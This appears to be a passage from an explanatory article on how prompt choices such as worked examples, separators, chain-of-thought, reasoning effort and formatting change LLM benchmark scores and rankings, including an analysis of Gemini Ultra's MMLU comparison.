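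As a remedy, Su and colleagues propose naming the separator in the prompt, with a line saying that the questions and answers are "separated by" a given character. This raised the average score in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by 1.5 to 27.9 points. The spread in scores matters more for comparability, though, and it narrowed in five combinations and widened in four. On MMLU it fell from 25.0 to 15.7 points for Qwen but hardly changed for either Llama model. The largest gains in average score were on CommonsenseQA, where the new line also identified the questions as multiple-choice for the first time. Some of the improvement may come from that information. It is safer for evaluators to fix one separator and publish it.

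### A fresh draw for every item

When every item uses the same set of examples, a larger benchmark does not average out the effect of which examples were drawn. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, propose drawing new examples for each item and varying other details of the prompt in the same way. A model then gets helpful examples on some items and unhelpful ones on others, and the effects largely cancel within a single run.

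Their argument rests on the variance of an average. Take a benchmark with *m* items, and let the examples vary while the items stay the same:

```
Var(score) = v/m + (1 − 1/m) · c
```

Here *v* is the average variance of the mark on one item, and *c* is the average covariance between the marks on two items. The covariance is positive if a set of examples that helps with one item tends to help with others. The first term shrinks as the benchmark grows, but the second does not. Drawing examples independently for each item brings *c* down to about zero, which leaves only the first term.

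Even a very weak link between items is enough to matter. With invented values of *v* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.001, the correlation between two items is only 0.01, and the standard deviation of the score in percentage points is:

| Number of items | One fixed draw | Fresh draw per item |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

With 1,000 items, an evaluator would have to average 11 full runs, each with its own fixed set of examples, to match the precision of one run that draws new examples for each item.

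Li and colleagues found a smaller saving in practice. Their method needed about three runs to reduce the standard deviation to two points, while the usual method needed about 6.5. Their method also varied more parts of the prompt, so fresh draws account for only some of this gain. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) reached a similar conclusion from HELM's data. For the same number of model calls, testing more items with one randomly chosen set of examples each was more reliable than testing fewer items with all three sets.

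The draw matters for rankings because models respond to it differently. A shared set would leave their order intact if a poor set lowered every model's score equally, but Li and colleagues found that the correlations between models' scores across sets were low, and in some cases negative. Their measure of the risk is the probability that an evaluation shows two models in the wrong order. If the true gap is *δ*, the standard deviations are *σ_A* and *σ_B*, and the correlation is *ρ*, this probability is:

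```
P(wrong order) = Φ( −|δ| / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρ·σ_A·σ_B) )
```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two models that are truly two points apart, on the 1,000-item benchmark above. With one fixed draw and no correlation, the wrong model comes out ahead about 33% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9 the figure is 9%, and with fresh draws it is 8% even without any correlation.

The method estimates a model's average performance over many possible prompts, which is more useful for comparing models than results from HELM's fixed sets. Those sets are closer to the situation of a user who has only five examples, and for that user the variation between sets is a real part of the result.

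Li and colleagues also tested whether the choice of examples affects stronger models. They ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with eight sets of examples on three benchmarks, and the best and worst runs differed by 7 to 12 points. They report that all six differences are statistically significant, but in each case they tested only the most extreme of the 28 possible pairs of runs. Four of the six p-values lie between 0.01 and 0.05, which is weak evidence after such a selection. The other two, both below 0.001, are much stronger evidence.

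### Do examples help reasoning models?

Developers of reasoning models advise against including examples in prompts, at least at first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance and recommends stating the problem and the output format directly.

The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* is more cautious and says that reasoning in the examples "may hurt" the model. DeepSeek therefore rewrote the few-shot prompts of three benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, as zero-shot prompts. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* guide recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding some only if the output has to meet complex requirements. It also warns that examples that don't closely match the instructions may produce poor results.

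The most direct test supports this advice for hard problems. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models solved problems similar to each test question, with full reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 1% to 5% with one example and 4% to 8% with three. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the smaller losses there could be noise, but accuracy fell for every model on both benchmarks.

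Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to models either copying steps from an example that looked similar but had a different structure, or failing to carry over a method that would have worked. Accuracy partly recovered when the researchers let a model reason with an example in view and then removed the example before the final answer.

In results from 2026, adding examples mostly lowered scores on reasoning tasks. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning under altered versions of real-world rules, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, reports that three examples lowered scores in mathematics and science but raised them for most models in question answering and summarization. The mathematics and science scores probably fell because the examples gave answers without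 reasoning, which led models to answer immediately.

However, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) argues that examples improve reasoning models' performance and reduce overthinking. In *Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025), examples reduced DeepSeek-R1's calculation errors on physics problems from six to four but raised its errors in breaking problems down from seven to eight, though these counts are too small to show much. Better examples may also do less harm. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that examples written by stronger models generally beat the standard ones, but rarely did much better than no examples. On balance, examples seem to help when they supply a convention the model cannot guess, and to hurt when they interfere with reasoning it would have done anyway.

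### Comparing a 5-shot score with a zero-shot score

No fixed correction can convert zero-shot scores into few-shot scores, because examples raise some scores and lower others, by varying amounts. DeepSeek-R1 gained 14.5 points from 30 examples when labeling reviews, while its later version lost up to 12 points with examples in *Absurd World*. For an older model trained only to continue text, a zero-shot score may mostly reflect a failure to follow the expected format, so comparing it with another model's 5-shot score would exaggerate the difference in ability.

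*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) points out that "zero-shot" means something very different for reasoning models, since they reason even without examples. If one model answers immediately after five examples and another reasons at length after none, their scores come from tests that differ in the number of examples and the amount of reasoning, as well as the model.

An evaluator can test whether the number of worked examples explains one model's lead over another by running both models with each number of examples. If the same model leads both times, the number of examples does not explain its lead. If the order changes, the evaluator should report which model leads under each condition. Readers who have only published scores need to check the prompt behind each one, and the labels in a table may not be enough. For example, DeepSeek's results table labels the reading test DROP "3-shot"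 but has no such label for MMLU-Pro, even though DeepSeek had changed that benchmark's usual few-shot prompt to a zero-shot one.

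## Chain-of-thought and the Gemini Ultra comparison

Google launched its Gemini models on December 6, 2023. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) wrote in *Introducing Gemini* that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. Google's product page listed scores of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4. Google noted in a footnote that evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques".

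OpenAI had published GPT-4's 86.4% as an ordinary 5-shot score. Gemini Ultra's 90.04% came from what Google calls uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought, in which the model generated 32 chains of thought for each question. With 5-shot prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, 2.7 points below GPT-4.

### How uncertainty routing picks an answer

The method builds on majority voting, also known as self-consistency. The evaluator draws several chains of thought for the same question, with enough randomness that they differ, and takes the most common final answer. *BRAID* (2025) presents this as a way to reduce the damage from any single chain that goes wrong. Google added a fallback for questions on which the chains disagree:

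1. The model writes *k* chains of thought, each ending in a letter. Google used 32 for Gemini Ultra and 8 for the smaller Gemini Pro.
2. Software finds the most common letter and its share of the *k* votes.
3. If that share is above a threshold *τ*, this letter is the answer.
4. If not, the software ignores the votes and uses the model's greedy answer, the most probable one without any written reasoning.

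Suppose that for the train question from the first section (14:40 to 16:05, correct answer B, 85 minutes), 19 of the 32 chains end in B, 8 in C and 5 in A. B has 59% of the votes. With a threshold of 50%, the answer is B, which is correct. With a threshold of 70%, the evaluator uses the model's greedy answer instead, and if that is C, marks the question wrong even though the model's outputs are the same.

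According to *Gemini*, Google chose the threshold separately for each model, using MMLU's validation split (questions set aside for such choices), but the report gives no values. A threshold of zero always uses the vote and one of 100% always uses the greedy answer, so tuned routing should do at least about as well as the better of the two on the validation questions.

### The same method for both models

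Google also ran GPT-4 through the method, using OpenAI's public interface. The technical report gives enough figures to compare the two models in four ways:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot, as each developer reported it | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Greedy answer, measured by Google | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Majority vote over 32 chains | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
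| Uncertainty routing with 32 chains | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra by 2.8 |

Gemini Ultra leads only with routing. It also passes the human-expert score only with routing, and by just 0.2 points.

Combining two methods that score 84% and 85% can give 90% if they fail on different questions. Routing differs from the plain vote only on the questions where the chains disagree, so the greedy answers there must have added 5 points to Gemini Ultra's score. On the remaining questions, the vote must have added 6 points compared with the greedy answers. If a fifth of the questions fell below the threshold, the greedy answers to them were 25 percentage points more accurate than the votes.

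Google's explanation is that sampled reasoning can do worse than the most probable answer when a model is clearly inconsistent. That may be true of Gemini Ultra, but GPT-4 gained nothing from the fallback, and its whole 3.1-point improvement came from the vote. The figures support the claim that Gemini Ultra benefits more from this method, which is narrower than the claim that it is better at MMLU.

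The 5-shot scores aren't directly comparable either, because each company wrote its own prompt. In Google's own measurements without written reasoning, the two models scored almost the same. HELM's lower score for GPT-4 doesn't establish which model does better, because HELM scored every closed model below its developer's figure. With plain prompting, the evidence suggests a small lead for GPT-4 or a tie.

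### Google's case and the replies

Pichai and Hassabis argued that the new approach let Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions" instead of relying on its first impression. This is a reasonable aim for a test of a model's best performance. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* recounts that Google's Jeff Dean also defended the comparison. He pointed out that the technical report compares the models under the same conditions, and that Gemini Ultra still scores higher than GPT-4 when both get 32 chains.

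The objection concerns the figures Google advertised. Mai and Liang wrote that the launch post's was "not a controlled comparison", since the special method had raised Gemini Ultra's score by more than six points. Dean's defense holds for the technical report but not for the product page, where readers would see a lead of 3.6 points and learn that the methods differed only if they noticed the footnote.

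Other rows of the report's table are mismatched too. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, *Gemini* compares Gemini Ultra's 94.4%, from a majority vote over 32 chains, with GPT-4's 92.0%. The text describes the prompting technique as the same, but the table attributes GPT-4's score to fine-tuning and 5-shot chain-of-thought prompting. The MMLU row has only a 5-shot score for GPT-3.5 (70%), next to Gemini Pro's 79.13% with routing. When both models use 5-shot prompting, Gemini Pro's lead is 1.8 points instead of 9.

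Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, replied within a week with *Steering at the Frontier*, which reported 90.10% for GPT-4 on MMLU using Medprompt, a method its researchers had first developed for medical questions. Medprompt combines the answers from several calls to the model, and it scored 89.1% with five calls and 89.56% with 20. To reach 90.10%, the researchers added simpler prompts and a rule for merging the two sets of answers. That rule relied on token probabilities that the public could not yet get from GPT-4.

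MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the 0.06-point gap between GPT-4's new score and Gemini Ultra's equals eight or nine questions. The comparison was also as uneven as Google's. Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* objected that Microsoft had no access to Gemini Ultra and so could not know what it would score with Medprompt. GPT-4 now had MMLU scores of 84.2%, 86.4%, 87.3% and 90.1%, and this range of almost six points was larger than the lead Google had advertised.

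Outsiders couldn't test Gemini Ultra at launch, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested Gemini Pro. According to The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study*, they got 64.1% with 5-shot prompting and 60.6% with chain-of-thought prompting, while Google reported 71.8% and 79.13%. Mai and Liang's figure of 65.2% may come from another version of the study. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the score in Carnegie Mellon's tests but raised it in Google's. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Google's 79.13% includes routing and the Carnegie Mellon researchers counted refusals as wrong answers.

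### Where written reasoning raises scores

Whether a mismatch in chain-of-thought prompting matters depends heavily on the questions. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answers. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

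They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Reasoning raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K but made little or no difference on most tests of commonsense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. The equals sign is a crude marker for mathematics, but the result shows how uneven the effect is within one benchmark. If one model reasons and another answers at once, the comparison between them will be distorted much more in mathematics than in history or law.

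To find out why reasoning helps, Sprague and colleagues split math and logic problems into two stages. A model first wrote a plan, for instance as a short Python program, and then either the model or ordinary software carried it out. Models that answered immediately after writing a plan usually missed most of the gain from written reasoning. They did much better when they worked through the plan step by step, and in most cases results were better still when software ran it. Written reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by letting a model keep track of intermediate results, which few commonsense questions require.

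Chain-of-thought prompting can also lower scores. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* found that it did so on visual recognition, on learning statistical patterns implicitly, and on sorting items by a pattern with exceptions. It doesn't always help much on difficult problems either. *QuantumBench* (2025) prompted ten non-reasoning models to think step by step about quantum science problems, and the improvements were generally small.

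### Models that reason without being asked

In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt led GPT-3 to write out its reasoning and raised its accuracy on GSM8K from about 10% to 40%. By 2024, chat models often wrote out their reasoning without being asked, so adding the phrase could have little effect.

*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tried to reproduce five prompting effects reported in earlier papers. It tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 150 hand-checked questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks. It reports that the two papers that introduced chain-of-thought prompting found average improvements of about 40% and 36%, but its own tests of the method found an average improvement of 0%. The largest gain on any benchmark, 2.8 points on the arithmetic questions of NumGLUE,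 was not statistically significant.

Assigning the model an expert role and adding emotional appeals such as "This is very important to my career" each raised scores by about one point, but neither gain was significant. Describing the user as educated or uneducated made no significant difference. Repeating the question helped the two Llama 3 models but none of the others.

These results are good evidence that the added sentence no longer does much, but weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. Vaugrante and colleagues' baseline prompt told models to put the final answer after a marker and did not stop them from reasoning first. GPT-4o's replies averaged 531 characters with the baseline prompt, far more than a bare answer needs, and 931 with the added sentence. Vaugrante and colleagues reply that the result also held for GPT-3.5, which often didn't reason unless asked. However,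 their samples are small for judging single models. With 150 questions, one Llama model's 8.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant.

In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how much the baseline matters. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. When they told 29 open-weight models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time.

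They therefore compared chain-of-thought prompting with two baselines, asking the model to answer directly and forcing it to do so. The most accurate of their 36 models, a commercial model with its reasoning mode off, scored 2.7 points higher with chain-of-thought prompting than when asked to answer directly, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to. The 13.3-point gap between the baselines is presumably because many of the model's answers still contained reasoning when it was only asked to answer directly.

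This also affects comparisons between models. Switching to the forced baseline changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs, and it reduced the apparent advantage of stronger models. It also reversed the measured effect of 5-shot prompting in arithmetic, possibly because examples with bare answers change the requested baseline too. Sprague and colleagues had guarded against the problem by checking that direct replies gave the answer early, which makes their results on where reasoning helps more reliable.

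Reasoning models are trained to produce the step-by-step reasoning that prompts previously had to elicit. In 2024, *From Medprompt to o1* found that OpenAI's first such model, o1-preview, largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt even without special prompting. Majority voting still helped but was expensive. According to Ariel and colleagues, by late 2026 users could no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models, so evaluators could not get direct answers from them just by changing a setting.

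### Reasoning effort as the new setting

Most developers now let users choose how much a model reasons. The setting is usually called reasoning effort and has levels such as low, medium, high and "xhigh". Two scores for one model at different levels raise the same comparability problem as Gemini Ultra's 83.7% and 90.04%. Google's practice has changed accordingly, and the comparison table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* names the level for each rival, such as "Thinking (Max)" for Claude Opus 4.6 and "Thinking (xhigh)" for GPT-5.2.

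Labeling each model's reasoning effort shows that settings differ but doesn't remove the difference. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) points out that settings with the same name work through different mechanisms. *PetriBench* (2026) found that similarly labeled levels often led to very different numbers of reasoning tokens across model families. The scales also have different top levels. The ranking in *Chartography* (2026), a test of chart reading, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at "max", GPT-5.5 at "xHigh" and Grok 4.5 at "high".

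If an evaluator leaves the effort setting blank, the model uses its default level. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models used medium effort in that case, while the documented default for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was high. Defaults can differ even within one company. Anthropic's documentation listed high as the default effort for both Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but leaving the "thinking" option unset allowed Sonnet 5 to reason and turned reasoning off in Opus 4.8.

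Moon also ran two of these models with effort unset on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 and GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28. Because effort was unset, one model ran at high effort and the other at medium. A gap of two problems would be weak evidence even at equal effort.

If more effort always helped, an evaluator could run every model at its highest level and treat the result as its best performance. *PetriBench* did find that average accuracy rose with effort, with diminishing returns. *Bench the Weights* (2026), which gives AI agents 25 minutes to debug a neural network, found no consistent pattern. These are its average scores on nine problems:

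| Model | Low | Medium | High | xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49% | 35% | – | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26% | 32% | 35% | 30% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 17% | 17% | 26% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | 37% | – | 25% |

GPT-6.2 Sol scores twice as high as Gemini 4 Neon at xhigh effort but two points lower at medium. Much of this could be noise, since there are only nine problems and two runs of one model at the same effort level scored 18% and 28%. The evidence that Neon does better at medium effort is somewhat stronger, because it also scored higher there on the full set of 42 problems (37% against 28%), although it completely solved slightly more problems at xhigh. The time limit may explain part of the result, because an agent that reasons longer has less time left to act.

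Evaluators can compare models at the same label, the same number of tokens, the same cost, or each model's best level. Matching labels is the least informative because the same label can mean different amounts in different models. Matching cost is useful for a buyer with a fixed budget. Using each model's best level is useful for measuring what a model can do at all, provided the evaluator picks that level using questions separate from the test set, as Google did with its routing threshold.

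*GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, treats each pair of model and effort level as a separate test-taker, so it doesn't have to choose a single level. It places all of them on one ability scale using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. In the simplest version of that method, a gain of 0.4 on the scale raises a 50% chance of success to about 60%. In quantitative reasoning, moving from low to medium effort added 0.37, and moving from medium to high added another 0.22. In world knowledge, moving from medium to high added only 0.12 to 0.13. A one-level mismatch in effort can therefore affect scores more in some parts of a benchmark than in others, as the presence or absence of written reasoning did on MMLU.

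## Formatting alone: the FormatSpread experiment and its critics

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a model's score changes when only the prompt's formatting does, for example from "Question:" to "QUESTION -". Such changes add no instruction, worked example or request for reasoning. Sclar and colleagues varied many formatting details at once and kept the worked examples and their order fixed. Su and colleagues later varied only the character between worked examples.

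The FormatSpread experiment used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with human-written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice, and in the rest, the model sorted texts into categories. The models were three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5, all long since superseded.

### A grammar for equivalent formats

Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt formats. A format consists of fields, each with a descriptor ("Question"), a separator (": ") and a space for the text. A string such as a line break joins the fields. Answer options also have a numbering style (A, 1 or I) and a wrapper, such as round or square brackets. FormatSpread can replace any of these with another value from a fixed list. It can change a descriptor's capitalization but not its words, so the experiment doesn't test paraphrased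 instructions.

Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors. These two would qualify:

```
Question: A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:05. How long is the journey?
(A) 65 minutes
(B) 85 minutes
(C) 125 minutes
(D) 145 minutes
Answer:
```

```
QUESTION - A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:05. How long is the journey?
[I] 65 minutes
[II] 85 minutes
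[III] 125 minutes
[IV] 145 minutes
ANSWER -
```

Some extra rules keep the resulting formats natural. If the original has the same separator after "Question" and "Answer", both must change together. If the numbering changes, any instruction that mentions the labels must change to match. Sclar and colleagues took the values from formats people typically write, so an evaluator could plausibly have chosen any of them.

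### Searching for the best and worst format

Measuring the spread exactly for 320 formats on 1,000 items would take 320,000 model calls per task. Splitting, say, 51,200 calls evenly would test each format on only 160 items. At around 50% accuracy, a score from 160 items has a standard error of about four points, so the highest and lowest of 320 such scores would partly reflect luck.

Sclar and colleagues' program, FormatSpread, treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines and must decide after each play which one to try next. Here each format is a machine, and each play is a batch of 20 items. FormatSpread picks the next format by Thompson sampling:

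1. For every format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy.
2. It draws one random value from each distribution.
3. It tests the format with the highest draw on the next batch and updates that format's distribution.

After using half the budget, the program starts searching for the worst format. It keeps all its counts but now tests the format with the lowest draw.

The distributions are Beta distributions. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and narrows as the two numbers grow. Each correct answer adds 1 to *a*, and each wrong one adds 1 to *b*. The starting values depend on the accuracy of the task's original format, and an accuracy of 50% gives Beta(5, 5). Suppose three formats have each had one batch, with these invented results:

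| Format | Correct out of 20 | Distribution | Mean | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 12 | Beta(17, 13) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| G | 11 | Beta(16, 14) | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| H | 8 | Beta(13, 17) | 0.43 | 0.47 |

G has the highest draw, so it gets the next batch even though F has the higher mean. If the model answers 15 of those 20 items correctly, G moves to Beta(31, 19), with a mean of 0.62, and will have the highest draw in most later rounds. When the search turns to the worst format, H is the most likely to have the lowest draw. If the model then gets 7 of 20 right with H, H's mean falls to 0.40, and the estimated spread is 22 points. The program has used only 20 calls on F, which is neither best nor worst.

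With 51,200 calls, Thompson sampling came within one point of the true spread, compared with four points for splitting the calls evenly across formats and 11 for another bandit rule. Improving a format step by step would not have worked, because when Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in only 32% to 34% of cases, about the 33% expected by chance. FormatSpread needs no access to a model's weights, so they could run it on GPT-3.5, at an average cost of under $10 per task.

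### The 76 points and the median

The best-known result, a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats for LLaMA-2-13B, came from a test of ten random formats per task. The median spread across tasks and models in that test was 7.5 points. Sclar and colleagues then ran the full search over 320 formats on two models. The table gives spreads in percentage points, and the prompts for LLaMA-2-70B included one worked example.

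| Model | Scoring | Median task | Top quarter of tasks | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | option probabilities | 17.1 | 29.2 or more | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | generated text | 6.4 | 14.8 or more | 56.2 |

The 76-point gap is therefore not the largest in the paper, but it is in the abstract, which is probably why others repeat it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) still cites the figure as evidence of how sensitive models are.

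The maximum spread comes from a single task and grows as more formats are tested. Testing 20 formats instead of 10 should raise the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. The median spread describes an ordinary task, but it also compares the best format with the worst, and an evaluator who picks a format without testing it will rarely pick either. In a test with 500 formats per task, the median standard deviation was about four points. If scores follow a normal distribution, two randomly chosen formats would differ by about 4.5 points on average.

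Changing the format can reverse which model scores higher. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, it trailed by at least two points with another format about 14% of the time. Both results were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals. Evaluators cannot avoid the problem by finding one format that suits every model. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, little better than chance. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range of scores over plausible formats.

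Their most extreme examples suggest that formatting can change scores by biasing the model toward particular categories. On a task with four categories, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would get about 25%, and ranking the options always yields a valid answer, so the model must have favored wrong categories, as it would if it chose one rare category almost every time. When Sclar and colleagues scored generated text instead, the same change appears to have lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%, so the better format for this task depended on the scoring rule.

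### The artifact objection

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They say models give much the same answers with every template but word them differently, and the scoring rule misses some of those wordings. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families) and three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each model answered questions from six benchmarks using 12 templates, which varied the instructions as well as the option labels.

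Hua and colleagues scored the answers with conventional rules and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and checked whether the reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points with conventional scoring and 0.5 points with the judge.

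The rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which for *K* models is:

```
ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / ( K · (K² − 1) )
```

Here *d* is the number of places a model moves between two templates. The correlation is 1 if no model moves and averages 0 for unrelated rankings. The table gives the mean over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Conventional rule | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
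|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

The first three rows compare the four open models. NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, has results only for Llama and the three commercial models. The MATH row covers all seven models.

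MATH supports the objection particularly well because its conventional rule recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions and gives rankings as stable as the judge's. Evaluators can therefore get stable results without a judge if they write a good enough extraction rule. The problem also affects older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%.

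### How far the objection reaches

For GPQA Diamond, the last column of the table makes the rankings look more stable than they are. A correlation of 0.50 among four models corresponds to an average Σ*d*² of about 5. If three stronger models are added and always take the top three places in the same order, the correlation rises to 0.91, even though the order of the other four varies as much as before. This is close to the 0.90 that Hua and colleagues report. The judge helped on this benchmark, but the order of the four open models still depended heavily on the template.

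Judges also make mistakes. Three students marked 600 replies per benchmark, and Hua and colleagues compared their majority verdicts with the judge's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.92 overall but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students also disagreed with each other most. Errors that affect every template equally leave the spread unchanged, but some errors are uneven. The standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's ARC-Challenge scores was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. A lenient judge could also hide real variation by reading a correct answer into an ambiguous reply.

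The students' marks show that templates changed some of the answers themselves. On 27% of questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the reply was correct, and for Gemma-2 on GPQA Diamond the figure was 48%. Hua and colleagues take the remaining 73% as evidence that templates hardly matter. That is true of average scores, where gains on some questions offset losses on others, but not of individual answers.

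The objection does not refute FormatSpread's results either. Except for GPT-3.5, Sclar and colleagues' main results come from ranking the valid options, so no answer could be lost in extraction. Hua and colleagues would count this as rigid scoring too, and the method failed badly in their own test. However, several of their templates asked for a sentence such as "I have chosen option [choice]", so comparing the options' probabilities at the start of the reply probably measured them in the wrong place, as in Verma's test of the chat format. Sclar and colleagues' prompts, by contrast, contained worked examples that showed where the answer goes.

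In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) ran eight small models on 52 tasks in ten formats, with two worked examples in each prompt. They scored the models both by exact match on generated text and by option probabilities, which allows a direct comparison of the two methods under similar conditions. The table shows the standard deviation across formats, in percentage points, for four of the models.

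| Model | Generated text | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.0 | 1.5 |

Here, comparing probabilities is the steadier method for every model, whereas Hua and colleagues found that it caused the instability. The two results are consistent if the instability comes from a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring rule, which can occur with either method. Sclar and colleagues had seen the same problem when scoring generated text. Median spreads rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, and formats with low accuracy also tended to produce fewer valid answers. The correlation between accuracy and the share of valid answers was above 0.93 for the Falcon models but only between 0.64 and 0.76 for LLaMA-2, where other causes may play a larger part.

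### Brittlebench and newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and found that they are still sensitive to changes in existing benchmark questions that leave the correct answer the same. Many of these changes, such as typos, deleted words and paraphrases, go beyond formatting. The closest to Sclar and colleagues' changes is padding, which adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.

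The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, to the most harmful change of each type. Romanou and colleagues averaged accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks, using prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Padding | Word-level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 8.5 |
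| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 9.4 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive as smaller ones. Their figures support this for word-level changes but not for padding, which lowered the two commercial models' scores far less than the smaller models'. Claude Opus 4.5 gained about a point from added spaces or line breaks. But results vary a lot between benchmarks, and the 95% interval for GPT-5's loss from padding runs from 0 to 10.9 points. The typos are also severe, since by default each word has a 50% chance of being selected for alteration.

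Romanou and colleagues compared the ranking of the six open-weight models on each task before and after each change. The mean rank correlation was 0.91 when they added spaces around punctuation, but 0.67 with quotation marks at the ends of the text and 0.63 with line breaks. The ranking on a single benchmark can thus depend on a few quotation marks or line breaks. Rankings by average score over several benchmarks change much less. In their tables, line breaks leave the order of the six average scores unchanged, and quotation marks only swap the two smallest Qwen models.

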